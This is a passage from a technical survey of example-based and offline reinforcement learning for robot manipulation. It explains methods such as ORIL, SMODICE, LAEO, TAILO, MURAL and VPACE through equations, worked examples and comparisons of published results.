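| Negative steps to success | Outcome label for each attempt | −2 | −1 | 0 |

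C-learning gives B and G the same odds because it starts counting at the next state, which is G for both. The probability from eVTA0 has no discount, and every attempt in the chain succeeds, so it is 1 in every state and doesn't distinguish A from B. If each of the two moves had a 20% chance of failing and ending the attempt, the probability would be 0.64 at A, 0.8 at B and 1 at G. This probability therefore measures risk, while the step count measures time and RCE's discounted odds combine both.

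RCE's classifier also takes an action as input, so the policy can use it directly. eVTA0's estimate depends only on the camera images so far and provides the reward for a separate algorithm. The reward is the estimate minus 1, so that the agent can't collect reward by prolonging an attempt. Like $\log D$, this reward is never positive, so it can favour an early crash if crashing ends the attempt.

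Failed attempts get a label between 0 and 1 that rises with their similarity to successful ones, because the developers considered 0 too harsh for attempts that ran out of time close to success. The theory covers only labels that record true outcomes, so these labels may make the model's estimates too high for near misses.

The developers trained eVTA0 on 1,600 labelled attempts and tested it on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated arm tasks in four groups of ten. They took a policy that had learned from demonstrations and trained it with eVTA0's reward for 6,400 more episodes, not counting the 1,600 labelled attempts. This raised success rates by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the group. On the group with the longest tasks, the success rate rose by 10.8 points with eVTA0's reward and 2.2 points with the step-counting reward, but fell by 1.4 points with a plain reward for success.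 The published settings list only one random seed.

On physical robots, the developers alternated between retraining eVTA0 on new attempts and improving the policy. Success rates rose by 20 to 26 points over the starting policy, and were 8 to 12 points higher than when eVTA0 was not retrained. VICE also alternates between these two steps, but eVTA0 is retrained on attempts with recorded outcomes, so real successes are still labeled as successes even when they become common.

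## Learning from a fixed dataset without rewards

VICE, RCE and eVTA0 all learn from data that the agent keeps collecting, but sometimes the agent can't be allowed to practise. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) points out that trial and error is expensive in robotics and can be unethical in healthcare, but that both fields have stored records of past behaviour.

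In the offline version of example-based control, the agent has a large log of transitions $(s,a,s')$ without rewards, a small set of success examples and no way to gather more data. The log may include data from people steering the robot, scripted movements and policies trained for other tasks. The agent uses the log to learn how the world responds to actions and the success examples to learn which results the user wants.

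### Why errors persist

Online, VICE can correct a false success once the policy starts to produce it. Offline, the policy's new states never reach the classifier.

The classifier also has to score the same unlabeled episodes that served as its negative examples, and a large network can memorise them. In ORIL, Żołna and colleagues therefore train the reward model on only half of the unlabeled episodes, then use it to label all of them.

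The learned values can also be wrong for actions that the log doesn't contain. Temporal-difference learning estimates the value of a state from the value of the action that the policy would take there. Suppose the log shows the robot only pulling a drawer straight, and the network gives an untried sideways pull a value of 0.9 when its true value is 0. A policy that picks the highest estimate will choose the sideways pull. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the previous step then gets a value of about 0.89, and the error spreads back to the start in the same way. An online agent would try the sideways pull, fail and lower the estimate.

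### Labelling the log with a learned reward

ORIL trains a reward model, uses it to label every stored state, and runs offline reinforcement learning on the labelled data. Its positive examples are whole demonstrations, so they include states leading up to the finished task as well as the finished task itself. It uses the positive-unlabeled loss described earlier, with the log as the unlabeled set and the class prior $\eta$ set to 0.5 for every task. The published algorithm omits Kiryo and colleagues' limit at zero and relies on randomly distorted images and the split log to prevent memorisation.

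For the last step, ORIL uses critic-regularised regression (CRR), which trains a value function $Q$ on the learned rewards and a policy with the loss

$$-\log \pi(a \mid s)\;\mathbb{1}\big[\,Q(s,a) > Q(s,\pi(s))\,\big]$$

Here $a$ is the stored action and $\pi(s)$ is an action sampled from the policy. The indicator equals 1 when the stored action has the higher value and 0 otherwise, so the policy learns to copy only the stored actions with higher values than its own samples. The value function can still assign too high a value to a sideways pull, but the policy doesn't learn to copy one because the dataset contains none.

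Żołna and colleagues tested ORIL on four tasks with a simulated arm, using camera images. Each task had 8,000 episodes, of which 161 to 298 successful ones served as demonstrations. The table gives the average return for two of the tasks. Episodes last 400 steps, and each solved step earns 1. The "Fixed labels" method gives demonstrations a reward of 1 and everything else 0, as SQIL does.

| Training method | Slide | Stack banana |
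|---|---|---|
| Copy the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Copy the whole log | 103 | 210 |
| CRR with fixed labels | 58 | 208 |
| CRR with an ordinary classifier | 173 | 232 |
| ORIL | 214 | 257 |
| CRR with the true reward | 312 | 300 |

ORIL beat both kinds of copying on all four tasks. Żołna and colleagues describe its results as close to those with the true reward, which is fair for stacking but overstated for sliding, where ORIL scored about a third lower. The positive-unlabeled loss improved on an ordinary classifier by 41 points for sliding and 25 for stacking.

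The experiments also included nine simulated control tasks, such as walking and swimming, with between 1 and 53 high-scoring episodes as demonstrations. ORIL did best on five tasks, tied with imitating the whole log on three, and did worse than it on one.

To avoid rewarding the arm's approach, Konyushkova and colleagues labelled frames in successful episodes 0 up to step $t_0$ and 1 afterwards. They labelled every frame in all other episodes 0. To refine these labels, they split the data into two halves, trained a classifier on each half and used it to relabel the other, repeating this for several rounds. The method used 181 to 371 successful episodes per task and was among the best on all four of their arm tasks. Copying the demonstrations earned only a third to two thirds of the return achieved with the true reward.

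A second version of their method is closer to learning from success examples. It uses only 16 to 47 successful episodes, with each frame labelled as solved or unsolved. Since episodes end 20 steps after the task is solved, these sets contain very roughly 320 to 940 solved frames. A classifier trained only on these episodes gave inconsistent results. When the researchers added the rest of the log as failures, the policy performed almost as well as the one trained on the true reward. Using up to eight times as many labelled episodes made little difference.

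Labeling the whole log as failure is wrong for many episodes. Based on the number of episodes sampled and the 1 in 16 sampling rate, between 36% and 74% of the log's episodes contain a success. But most frames of a successful episode come before the success, so a much smaller share of the individual labels is wrong.

In addition to the 16 to 47 labelled training episodes for each task, Konyushkova and colleagues used 59 to 101 episodes with a label on every frame to choose $t_0$, the learning rate and other settings. An offline user can't avoid this extra labelling by trying each policy on the robot.

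With CRR, their reward models did not have to be accurate, and some that scored poorly on the validation frames still produced good policies. D4PG, which shifts the policy's actions in whatever direction raises the value function's estimate, learned almost nothing on any task with a learned reward, though it reached reasonable returns on two tasks with the true one. Żołna and colleagues also got returns near zero when they combined D4PG with a GAIL-style reward.

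Konyushkova and colleagues suggest that CRR tolerates errors because it uses rewards only to decide which stored actions to copy. This limits the harm from false successes outside the log, since the log contains no actions that lead to them. But if some logged episodes leave the drawer a centimetre short and the classifier accepts them, CRR will copy those too.

### Matching the success examples without leaving the log

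The method of Ma and colleagues, SMODICE, starts from the objective they derived for success examples, which is to bring the policy's occupancy measure $d^\pi$ close to the distribution of examples $q$. Measuring that distance directly would require running the policy. Ma and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that brings in the log's own distribution, $d^O$:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi(s)\,\|\,q(s)\big) \;\leq\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\Big[\log\frac{q(s)}{d^O(s)}\Big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi(s,a)\,\|\,d^O(s,a)\big)$$

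In the first term, the reward is $R(s) = \log\big(q(s)/d^O(s)\big)$, the log-odds of an ideal classifier trained with success examples as positives and the logged data as negatives. The formula for the ideal classifier in the SMODICE paper has the two distributions swapped, which would reverse the sign of the reward. The second term penalises the policy for taking actions that are rare in the logged data.

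Minimising the bound means choosing an occupancy measure, but only some occupancy measures are possible, because an agent has to travel through intermediate states. Ma and colleagues add this restriction with a multiplier $V(s)$ for each state. They also allow other penalties in place of the KL divergence. With the $\chi^2$ divergence, which penalises squared differences, the problem becomes

$$\min_V\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\Big[\big(R(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)+1\big)^2\Big]$$

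where $s_0$ is a starting state. The multiplier $V$ behaves like a value function. Every term uses stored transitions, so the algorithm never has to evaluate an action that is missing from the log.

Finally, the policy imitates the log, with each transition weighted by

$$\xi(s,a) = \max\big(0,\;R(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)+1\big)$$

A transition has a weight of 2.5 if $R(s)+\gamma V(s')$ exceeds $V(s)$ by 1.5, a weight of 1 if the two are equal, and a weight of 0 if it falls short by 1 or more. The classifier, the value function and the policy train one after another, which avoids the instability of training a policy and a value function against each other.

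The classifier supplies all the information about the task. When Ma and colleagues set its reward to zero in tests with demonstrations, SMODICE no longer favoured the useful part of the log and did much worse. In a small grid world with one success state and a log of random movement, the full method learned a policy that spent 91.5% of its discounted time in that state and at most 1% in any other.

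In the larger tests of learning from outcomes, SMODICE received 300 success states per task and no demonstrations. A point had to reach one edge of a square, a four-legged robot had to get through a maze, and a robot arm had to move a kettle or open a microwave. The table compares SMODICE with a version of DEMODICE, a related method that uses the KL divergence. This version's classifier takes only states as input.

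| Task | Contents of the log | SMODICE | DEMODICE variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | Equal numbers of paths to each of four edges | 80.0 | 0.0 |
| Maze | 350,000 steps from the maze and 1 million random steps | 47.3 | 32.7 |
| Kettle | 137,000 steps of people steering the arm in a kitchen | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Microwave | The same kitchen data | 60.3 | 0.1 |

SMODICE also outperformed ORIL, RCE combined with an offline algorithm, and simply copying the log. RCE solved every task except the microwave task, but its performance fluctuated during training. Copying the log was enough for the kettle task because many people had moved the kettle first.

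The maze results show why a method's performance with demonstrations may not predict its performance with success examples. ORIL did better than SMODICE when given a complete demonstration, but far worse when given only goal states. The classifier can learn something about the route from a demonstration's intermediate states, but with only goal states, the offline algorithm has to find the entire route. The comparison isn't a full test of ORIL as published, however, because Ma and colleagues replaced its classifier with their own and its offline algorithm, CRR, with TD3-BC.

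The success examples were also easier to learn from than a user's would be, because Ma and colleagues took them from the log, using a reward function to find the solved states. The examples therefore had the same mix of successes as the log, as density-ratio methods require. The derivation also assumes that the log contains every state that can occur among the examples, but a user's own photographs may show states that the log lacks.

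The choice between KL and $\chi^2$ strongly affected some results. Ma and colleagues found that they could choose without a reward function by checking the imitation loss, which rose sharply at the start of training in the versions that later failed. They think this happens when the weights fall on the varied, low-quality part of the logged data, which is harder to imitate than a small set of consistent good behaviour.

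### Predicting which states will follow an action

A reward classifier learns from the success examples and then scores the log. Hatch and colleagues instead train a model on the log to predict which states tend to follow each action, then apply it to the success examples. They expected this method, LAEO (learning to achieve examples offline), to work better when there are few examples, since the log provides much more training data.

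The model is a classifier $\sigma(f(s,a,s_f))$ that takes a state, an action and a candidate future state $s_f$. For a positive example, the algorithm picks a stored state and action and a later state from the same trajectory, with short delays more likely than long ones. For a negative example, it takes the later state from anywhere in the log. Let $\beta$ be the policy that collected the data, or the mixture of policies if there were several. The ideal odds are

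$$e^{f(s,a,s_f)} = \frac{p^\beta(s_{t+}=s_f \mid s,a)}{p_\tau(s_f)}$$

where $p_\tau$ is the frequency of a state in the log. If an open-drawer state makes up 0.1% of the log but 0.4% of what follows a pull, the odds for that pull are 4.

To turn the odds into a value, we can write $Q^\beta$, the discounted sum of future rewards, as the average reward at a random future state $s_f$, divided by $1-\gamma$:

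$$Q^\beta(s,a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r(s_f)\big]}{1-\gamma}, \qquad s_f \sim p^\beta(s_{t+} \mid s,a)$$

Under Hatch and colleagues' assumption about the reward, $r(s) = c\,p_*(s)/p_\tau(s)$, this average over future states becomes an average over the success examples, whose distribution is $p_*$:

$$Q^\beta(s,a) = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s^*\sim p_*}\left[\frac{p^\beta(s_{t+}=s^* \mid s,a)}{p_\tau(s^*)}\right]$$

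The expression in brackets is $e^f$. The value of an action is therefore the average of the model's odds over the success examples, multiplied by a constant that doesn't affect which action is best. The method uses no reward model or temporal-difference learning.

C-learning estimates the same ratio, but it uses its own predictions at the next step so that the estimate reflects the current policy. LAEO uses futures recorded in the log, so it can evaluate only the policy that produced them. It then trains one new policy with an objective that favors high-value actions and includes a term for copying stored actions. Hatch and colleagues call this a single step of policy improvement and note that it may not find the best policy.

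Suppose a robot can open a drawer by the handle or with a hook. In half of the logged episodes it reaches for the handle, and then pulls 20% of the time and pushes 80%. Pulling always opens the drawer, and pushing never does. In the other half it uses the hook, which works half of the time. Ignoring the discount, reaching for the handle has a value of 0.2 under the logged behaviour and using the hook has a value of 0.5. A policy that takes the higher-valued action uses the hook and succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 35% in the log. The best policy reaches for the handle, pulls and always succeeds. LAEO undervalues the handle because it computes values under the logged behaviour, in which the robot usually pushes.

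In all but one set of their policy-training experiments, Hatch and colleagues also replaced the average odds with the average of their logarithm, $f$. This can change which action is preferred. For example, one action might have odds of 8 and 0.1 for two success examples, while another has odds of 2 for both. The first action has the higher average odds (4.05 versus 2) but the lower average logarithm (−0.11 versus 0.69). Averaging the logarithms favors actions that keep every success example reachable, which is unnecessary if the user would accept any of them.

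Hatch and colleagues tested LAEO on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using outcome states as the positive examples. Most datasets had about 4,000 trajectories, of which 45% to 50% succeeded. LAEO clearly did best at pushing an object, whether from coordinates or images, and at opening a window. At reaching, it did about as well as the reward-learning methods. Every method, including plain imitation, nearly always succeeded at closing a drawer.

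The comparison also included an ordinary classifier and a positive-unlabeled classifier with $\eta = 0.5$, labeled "ORIL" and "PURL" in the paper. Both used a version of TD3-BC instead of the CRR algorithm in the published ORIL. This change may partly explain LAEO's lead, since the choice of offline algorithm made a large difference in Konyushkova and colleagues' results.

Further tests on pushing from images fit the prediction about small sets of examples. LAEO did as well with one success example as with 200, while the ordinary classifier got worse with fewer. With 200 examples, expanding the dataset from about 31,000 to 300,000 trajectories helped LAEO but not the classifier method. With the camera placed so that the gripper hid the object during contact, LAEO succeeded 51.9% of the time and the classifier method 33.9%. Temporal-difference learning has difficulty with hidden objects because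 it bases its estimates of the future on an image that lacks important information.

LAEO's model can also be used for new tasks without retraining. Hatch and colleagues took a model trained only on data from closing a drawer and gave it one success example for each of six tasks, including opening the drawer and closing it halfway. At every step, a search procedure used the model to evaluate thousands of possible actions and picked one with a high predicted chance of leading to the example. This method had some success on all six tasks, while random actions never succeeded. It works only if the training data contains the movements the new task needs.

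### Copying the trajectories that lead to success

*A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* presents TAILO, a method that learns neither a value function nor a model of the future. It scores each stored state with a success classifier, adds up the scores that come later in the same trajectory, and imitates actions in proportion to the total:

$$W(s_i,a_i) = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\gamma^j\,e^{\alpha R(s_{i+j})}$$

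$R$ is the classifier's log-odds and $\alpha = 1.25$, so each term is the odds raised to the power 1.25. The formula treats the last state of a trajectory as repeating forever. This suits success examples because a trajectory that ends with the drawer open continues to score highly.

If the odds are 20 for an open drawer and 0.05 for a closed one, the terms are 42.3 and 0.024. With $\gamma = 0.98$, an action taken 100 steps before the drawer opens has a total weight of about 280, while an action in a trajectory that never opens it has a weight of 1.2. The successful trajectory would have as much influence as about 240 failed ones.

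TAILO scores trajectories with a positive-unlabeled classifier ($\eta = 0.2$) and uses the 80% with the lowest average scores as negatives for a second classifier. Using that many as negatives makes sense only if few trajectories are useful. In one test, 25% of the trajectories in the log headed for the right goal, so TAILO used at least one in five of these useful trajectories as negatives.

TAILO is designed to handle logs with missing steps. The TAILO paper explains why SMODICE fails on such logs when it uses the KL divergence. In a complete log, most states appear twice, as the end of one transition and the start of the next. Lowering $V$ at such a state reduces one term of the loss and raises another. If the second transition is missing, only the reduction remains, and training can keep lowering $V$ at that state indefinitely.

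They tested this on four simulated walking and running robots. The positives were one complete demonstration without actions, and they deleted 5% to 50% of the log's transitions. SMODICE's value function often diverged, whereas TAILO's results hardly changed. This weakness matters less for the SMODICE scores in the table above, which come from the $\chi^2$ version.

TAILO's tests of learning from outcomes used up to 200 success states for the point and maze tasks and 500 for the kitchen tasks. TAILO did slightly better than SMODICE and RCE on the point, maze and microwave tasks, and all the methods were close to perfect on the kettle task. The differences were small and each method had three training runs, so these results suggest that TAILO is simpler than SMODICE and works about as well on complete logs.

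In the handle-and-hook example, TAILO would copy almost only the successful episodes. Out of 100 episodes, 10 succeed with the handle and 25 with the hook. The new policy would therefore reach for the handle 29% of the time, always pulling after it does, and use the hook the rest of the time. It would succeed 64% of the time, compared with 50% for LAEO, because TAILO copies a good first move together with the good second move that followed it. But it also copies the hook's lucky successes, which the robot can't repeat at will.

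### How much of the log has to be useful

All of these methods depend on finding good behaviour in the log, so their developers varied the amount of it. Żołna and colleagues doubled the size of the logs for four control tasks by adding episodes from poor policies. ORIL's return rose by 10% for turning an object with a finger and by 1% for walking, but fell by 13% for swimming and 27% for a running humanoid. Policies trained to copy the whole log did worse on every task after the change, including a drop of 37% for walking. Learned rewards therefore help to filter out bad data, though not always completely.

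Hatch and colleagues repeated three of their tasks with logs in which only 8% to 12% of trajectories succeeded, and LAEO still matched or beat the reward-learning methods. The positive-unlabeled classifier kept its prior of 0.5, even though solved states must have been a small part of those logs. As the earlier calculations show, a prior that high makes a classifier more likely to label failures as successes, so the test probably understates how well the positive-unlabeled approach can perform.

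One TAILO experiment on walking and running robots reduced the number of expert trajectories in the log from 200 to 40, alongside a million steps of random movement. This cut the expert share from about 17% of the steps to 4%. TAILO did better than SMODICE and ORIL on all four robots. The positives were again a demonstration, so the result shows that TAILO can find rare good behaviour when it is given an example of the whole behaviour. With success states alone, the classifier can recognise only the end, and the sum along the trajectory has to identify the rest.

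The methods also differ in whether they can combine parts of separate trajectories. Suppose half of the episodes reach the handle and stop, and the other half start there and open the drawer. ORIL and SMODICE can still learn the whole task, even though no single episode shows it, because a value function assigns a high value to being at the handle and passes that value back to the actions that led there. TAILO's sum runs along one recorded trajectory, so the episodes that stop at the handle get almost no weight. LAEO's training pairs also come from single trajectories, so none of them links reaching for the handle to an open drawer, and LAEO would have to rely on the network to generalise.

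Even with a value function, the robot can't learn to open the drawer unless the log contains an action that opens it. If the handle sticks and every logged pull was too weak, the success examples show an open drawer, but no logged action leads to it. The robot then has to try new actions, or someone has to add data from a person who can open the drawer.

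## Guiding exploration before the first success

A robot that can practise may discover a stronger pull that isn't in its log, but a success classifier may not guide it toward one. Suppose opening the drawer takes ten correct moves in a row, with four possible moves at each step. An agent that moves at random will get all ten right about once in a million attempts. Until then, it visits only failure states, and a perfect classifier returns nearly zero for all of them, so it is no easier to learn from than a sparse reward.

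Taking the logarithm doesn't solve this. If one closed drawer scores $10^{-9}$ and another $10^{-12}$, their log rewards differ by 6.9, but that gap comes from how the network extrapolates and doesn't reliably track progress. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) compares the problem to training an image generator, which also stops learning when the classifier that judges its pictures becomes perfect.

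Before the first success, a useful reward has to rank failures by whether they are worth exploring further. Smoothing the classifier produces a ranking, but the ranking can be wrong. Li and colleagues used a maze in which the agent has to follow a zigzag corridor to the opposite corner, and the open route first leads away from the goal. A smoothed classifier gives high scores to positions just across the last wall from the goal, because their coordinates are close to those of the success examples. An agent trained with VICE went to those positions and got stuck.

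### Fitting the classifier under both labels

MURAL keeps VICE's loop, with success examples as positives and visited states as negatives, but it computes the reward by a different rule, conditional normalized maximum likelihood (CNML). To score a state $s$, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds $s$ to the training data with the label "success", fits the classifier, and notes the probability $p_1$ that the classifier now gives to success at $s$.
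2. It changes the label to "failure", fits the classifier again, and notes the probability $p_0$ that this second classifier gives to failure at $s$.
3. It returns the share of the total that belongs to success:

$$r(s) = \frac{p_1}{p_1 + p_0}$$

If $s$ is unlike anything in the data, the classifier can easily fit either label, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the reward is about 0.5. If $s$ lies among many failures, the classifier can't label it a success without misclassifying nearby failures. With $p_1 = 0.10$ for success and $p_0 = 0.98$ for failure, the reward is 0.09.

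The result has a simple form when the classifier stores a separate number for every state. Suppose a state occurs $G$ times among the success examples and the agent has visited it $N$ times. The best-fitting probability of success is the fraction of positive labels, $G/(N+G)$. One more positive label changes it to

$$p_1 = \frac{G+1}{N+G+1}$$

and one more negative label gives a probability of failure of

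$$p_0 = \frac{N+1}{N+G+1}$$

The denominators cancel when we normalise:

$$r(s) = \frac{G+1}{N+G+2}$$

| Success examples of the state | Visits | Ordinary classifier | CNML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.50 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 98 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 98 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

For a state that never occurs among the examples, the reward is $1/(N+2)$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has visited it. The reward starts at 0.5 and falls with every visit, so the agent prefers states it has rarely visited. This is a count-based exploration bonus, a standard tool in reinforcement learning. The classifier provides it without a separate term in the reward.

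The last row shows that real successes still lose reward as the agent visits them, as they do in VICE. After 98 visits, a state with ten success examples scores well below a state the agent has never seen. MURAL limits this loss by fitting the classifier to a sample of 2,048 points, half of them success examples. If all the examples show the same state and the agent spends all its time there, the reward is $1025/2050 = 0.5$, the same as for a new state. If the examples are split equally among ten kinds of success and the agent stays at one of them, the reward there is about 0.09, which pushes the agent towards the other nine.

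### Direction from similar states

A count-based bonus treats all unvisited states alike, regardless of where the goal is. A neural network generalizes between similar states, so it can fit the success label to an unvisited state near the success examples more easily than the failure label. With $p_1 = 0.95$ and $p_0 = 0.60$, such a state scores 0.61, compared with 0.5 for a state far from all the data. The reward therefore rises towards the examples and falls wherever the agent has searched without success. In the maze, visits to the wrong side of the wall lower the reward there until other routes offer more.

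This depends on how readily the network generalises. A network large enough to memorise any single state under either label could return 0.5 for every new state, which would give no direction. It also depends on similar states being few steps apart. To test this, Li and colleagues divided the maze into a 16 by 16 grid and shuffled the coordinates, so that neighbouring positions no longer had similar descriptions. MURAL still solved the shuffled maze in most runs, as expected from its count-based bonus, while VICE did much worse, but MURAL learned more effectively with the original coordinates.

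CNML is too slow to use directly because every state needs two complete training runs, which took 15 to 21 seconds on the researchers' hardware. They estimated that 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning in the maze would take 4 hours and 13 minutes. Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021) reports that training one agent at that rate would take more than a month.

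MURAL approximates the two fits with meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new problems. It makes $2n$ practice problems from $n$ visited states. Each problem consists of the dataset plus one of those states, labelled as a success or a failure. The algorithm searches for starting weights from which a single gradient step gives a good fit to any of these problems. To score a state, it takes one gradient step from those weights for each label and normalises the results. It updates the starting weights every 1,000 steps in the environment.

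| Time on the maze task | Ordinary classifier | MURAL | Exact CNML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring one state | 0.0004 s | 0.009 s | 15.19 s |
| 1,000 steps of training | 23.5 s | 39.1 s | 4 h 13 min |

Across the tasks, the approximation scored a state 1,600 to 2,300 times as fast as exact CNML, and training took 1.4 to 2 times as long as with an ordinary classifier. The agent did much worse when the researchers left out the meta-learning but kept the single gradient step.

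During each fit, MURAL's approximation gives nearby states more weight, and the weight falls to a tenth at a distance that the researchers tuned for each task. Weighting by distance is reasonable for positions and joint angles, but pixel distance is misleading, so MURAL would need another way to measure how close states are when they are camera images.

### MURAL's tests

Li and colleagues tested MURAL in simulation on seven tasks, each with 150 success examples and five runs. Two were mazes for a moving point, and a third was a maze for a four-legged robot. In three others, a robot arm had to push a puck, open a door by 45 degrees, or lift a ball to a fixed point. In the last, a hand with 16 joints had to move an object across a table. The agents learned from coordinates. For the hand task, the classifier received only the object's position, so it didn't have to learn that the fingers' exact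 pose was irrelevant.

Li and colleagues compared MURAL with other methods, including VICE, VICE with a novelty bonus, exploration methods that don't use the success examples, and dynamical distance learning, which estimates how many steps separate the agent from a given goal. They also trained agents on the true sparse reward and on straight-line distance to the goal. MURAL learned faster than VICE and dynamical distance learning, and often ended with a higher success rate. It did about as well as the distance reward or better, but distance is a weak engineered reward in a maze, and the researchers expect that someone who knew the task well enough could write a better one.

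The novelty bonuses show that exploration alone doesn't account for the results. The researchers also trained the CNML classifier on visited states only, so that it worked purely as a bonus, and added its output to an ordinary classifier's reward, but this combination did poorly. By the end of training, MURAL had visited only about 70% of the states in a maze, mostly those that brought it closer to the examples.

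Exploration can also help when the examples are incomplete. In a two-sided maze, the agent started in the middle with five success examples at the far left. Five other rewarding places were closer to the start, on the right, but the agent could detect their reward only by reaching them. MURAL first headed left but kept exploring both sides, found the places on the right and switched to them. VICE went left and got stuck. This advantage requires a true reward that the agent can observe, because the success examples alone wouldn't tell it that the places on the right counted.

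### Practising simpler tasks

MURAL has to find the intermediate steps of a task from the end state and a measure of similarity. A user who knows some of those steps can supply examples of them. Ablett and colleagues do this in VPACE, the method used in the physical drawer experiment described at the start. For their simulated Panda arm, the user provides a set of success examples for each extra task (reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing).

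Each task has its own policy, value function and reward. A scheduler divides an episode into eight periods and chooses which policy controls the arm in each. Half the time it follows a short hand-written sequence, such as reach, lift, main task, release. Otherwise it picks the main task with probability 0.5 and each of the four simpler tasks with probability 0.125. All transitions go into one replay buffer. Learning is off-policy, so every policy can learn from the others' transitions. After training, only the main task's policy runs.

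Suppose a random policy has a 1 in 50 chance of reaching a block, the same chance of grasping it once reached, and the same chance of lifting it once grasped. It then lifts the block once in 125,000 tries. If the arm first learns each step to 90% reliability, it lifts the block in 73% of tries, which gives the main policy many chances to practise stacking.

The varied data makes the network more likely to overestimate values, and the value penalty described earlier corrects this. Without the penalty, Ablett and colleagues saw agents grasp two blocks at once or almost insert the wrong block. The network had assigned these states higher values than the success examples. Two existing methods for restraining value functions, adapted to the same setting, produced no successes.

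The experiments covered 19 simulated tasks, with 200 examples for each main or simpler task and five training runs per method. VPACE learned faster than SQIL and RCE and achieved better final results, especially on the two hardest tasks, which were inserting a block into a slot with less than 1 mm to spare and taking one block off another before stacking them. The penalty was far less effective on such tasks without practice on the simpler ones, so much of the gain came from that practice.

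Adding a novelty bonus to SQIL didn't help, and Ablett and colleagues suspect that it drew the agent away from the task. Together with Li and colleagues' results, this is fairly good evidence that an agent with success examples gains more from directed exploration than from a general novelty bonus.

Some of the simulated successes would be unacceptable on a real robot. In the original versions of two simulated-hand tasks, the trained policies struck a door handle without grasping it and threw a hammer at a nail. The end states matched the examples, but the examples did not restrict how the agent reached them. The researchers built modified versions in which the hand moves by small increments.

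On the physical arm, a person collected the examples for each task in less than a minute. Besides opening the drawer, the arm learned to open a door in about 200 minutes, while SQIL learned neither task. Exploration was easier than it sounds because the arm could move only along a line for the drawer and in a plane for the door. The robot also used a printed marker to measure how far each was open.

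### Against full trajectories and the true reward

Ablett and colleagues also compared kinds of feedback on the two hardest block tasks, keeping VPACE's practice schedule and value penalty throughout. Adding 200 states from expert trajectories to the 200 success examples, with or without the expert's actions, lowered the agent's best performance. They suggest that the agent earned the same reward for intermediate states as for finished ones, so it could collect reward without finishing the task.

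That explanation fits the earlier point that a state halfway through a demonstration isn't a success. It also means the experiment shows only that mixing trajectory states into a set of success examples can hurt. A method designed for demonstrations might use the same trajectories better.

In the other comparison, the agent received the true sparse reward but no examples, and it never completed either main task. As in the VICE experiments, the agent without examples could learn about the goal only after reaching it by accident. The researchers call these results preliminary.

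VPACE also did reasonably well with fewer examples. Halving the number to 100 per task slightly hurt performance on insertion. With only 10, performance fell substantially, though on the unstacking task VPACE still did far better than the other methods did with 200. The user still has to choose suitable simpler tasks, and that choice gives the agent some of the same information about how to do the task that a demonstration would.

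Some agents may need less help than this. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) uses contrastive reinforcement learning, which, like LAEO, learns to predict which states will follow an action. The user supplies one difficult goal state, and the agent tries to reach it in every episode, even before it is able to. The paper reports that exploration and skills emerge on four hard manipulation and maze tasks without rewards, demonstrations or intermediate goals. The agent still trains its policy on many other goals, and it did worse when it trained the policy only on the single goal.

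### After the first success

Once an agent has succeeded, its own history shows which states lie on the way. Success visitation matching, the method in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, turns that history into a dense reward. It sorts the agent's episodes into successes and failures, and compares how often each state and action occurs in the two groups:

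$$r(s,a) = r^{\text{out}}(s) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{w^+(s,a)}{w^-(s,a)}\right)$$

Here $r^{\text{out}}$ is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the frequencies in successful and failed episodes, and the clip keeps the logarithm between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. If grasping the handle is eight times as common in successful episodes as in failed ones, the logarithm is 2.08, and with $\lambda = 0.05$ the agent gets an extra reward of 0.10 for grasping it. In practice, the ratio comes from a trained classifier's odds.

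Unlike VICE, this method counts the agent's own successes as positive examples, so it keeps rewarding them as they become common. It therefore needs an outcome label for every episode. These labels came from the simulator or, on the physical robot, from a person.

The theorem covers environments in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. For any past episodes and any positive $\lambda$ and $\beta$, a policy that maximises the new reward also maximises the chance of success within the episode. A state from which success is no longer possible never appears in a successful episode, so the agent gets the minimum reward there, $-\lambda\beta$, at every step. In any other state it gets at least that much, and success adds 1. With $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\beta = 20$, the minimum is $-1$ per step, so an agent with 100 steps left and no way to succeed gets $-100$. An agent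 that can still succeed can get at least $-99$, so giving up the chance of success never increases its total reward.

The proof fails if outcomes are random, because one lucky success doesn't mean the agent can succeed from that state again. It also assumes exact counts, whereas the experiments used neural networks, and it doesn't show that learning will be faster.

The reward also doesn't help the agent find its first success. With no successful episodes, $w^+$ is zero everywhere and every action gets the same penalty. The main experiments avoided this problem by starting from policies that had learned from demonstrations and already succeeded occasionally. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, these policies had initial success rates from 1% to 55%, and the agent recorded 20 episodes before training. At a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success in those 20 episodes is 18%.

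From that starting point, the dense reward raised average success above 80% in each group of kitchen tasks. Agents trained with it generally learned faster or reached higher final success rates than those trained with the plain outcome reward or several other shaping methods, including a novelty bonus. A physical robot arm also exceeded 80% success on three tasks, including opening a drawer. With the outcome reward alone, the arm made no progress on the drawer or on a pick-and-place task.

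In one simulated benchmark, where the agents learned from scratch with 200 demonstrations, the method beat the plain outcome reward but did no better than GAIL, which ignores outcome labels. The researchers think the method's reward and GAIL's were nearly the same here because both classifiers began with the same positive examples and a policy that always failed.

### What theory says about the number of attempts

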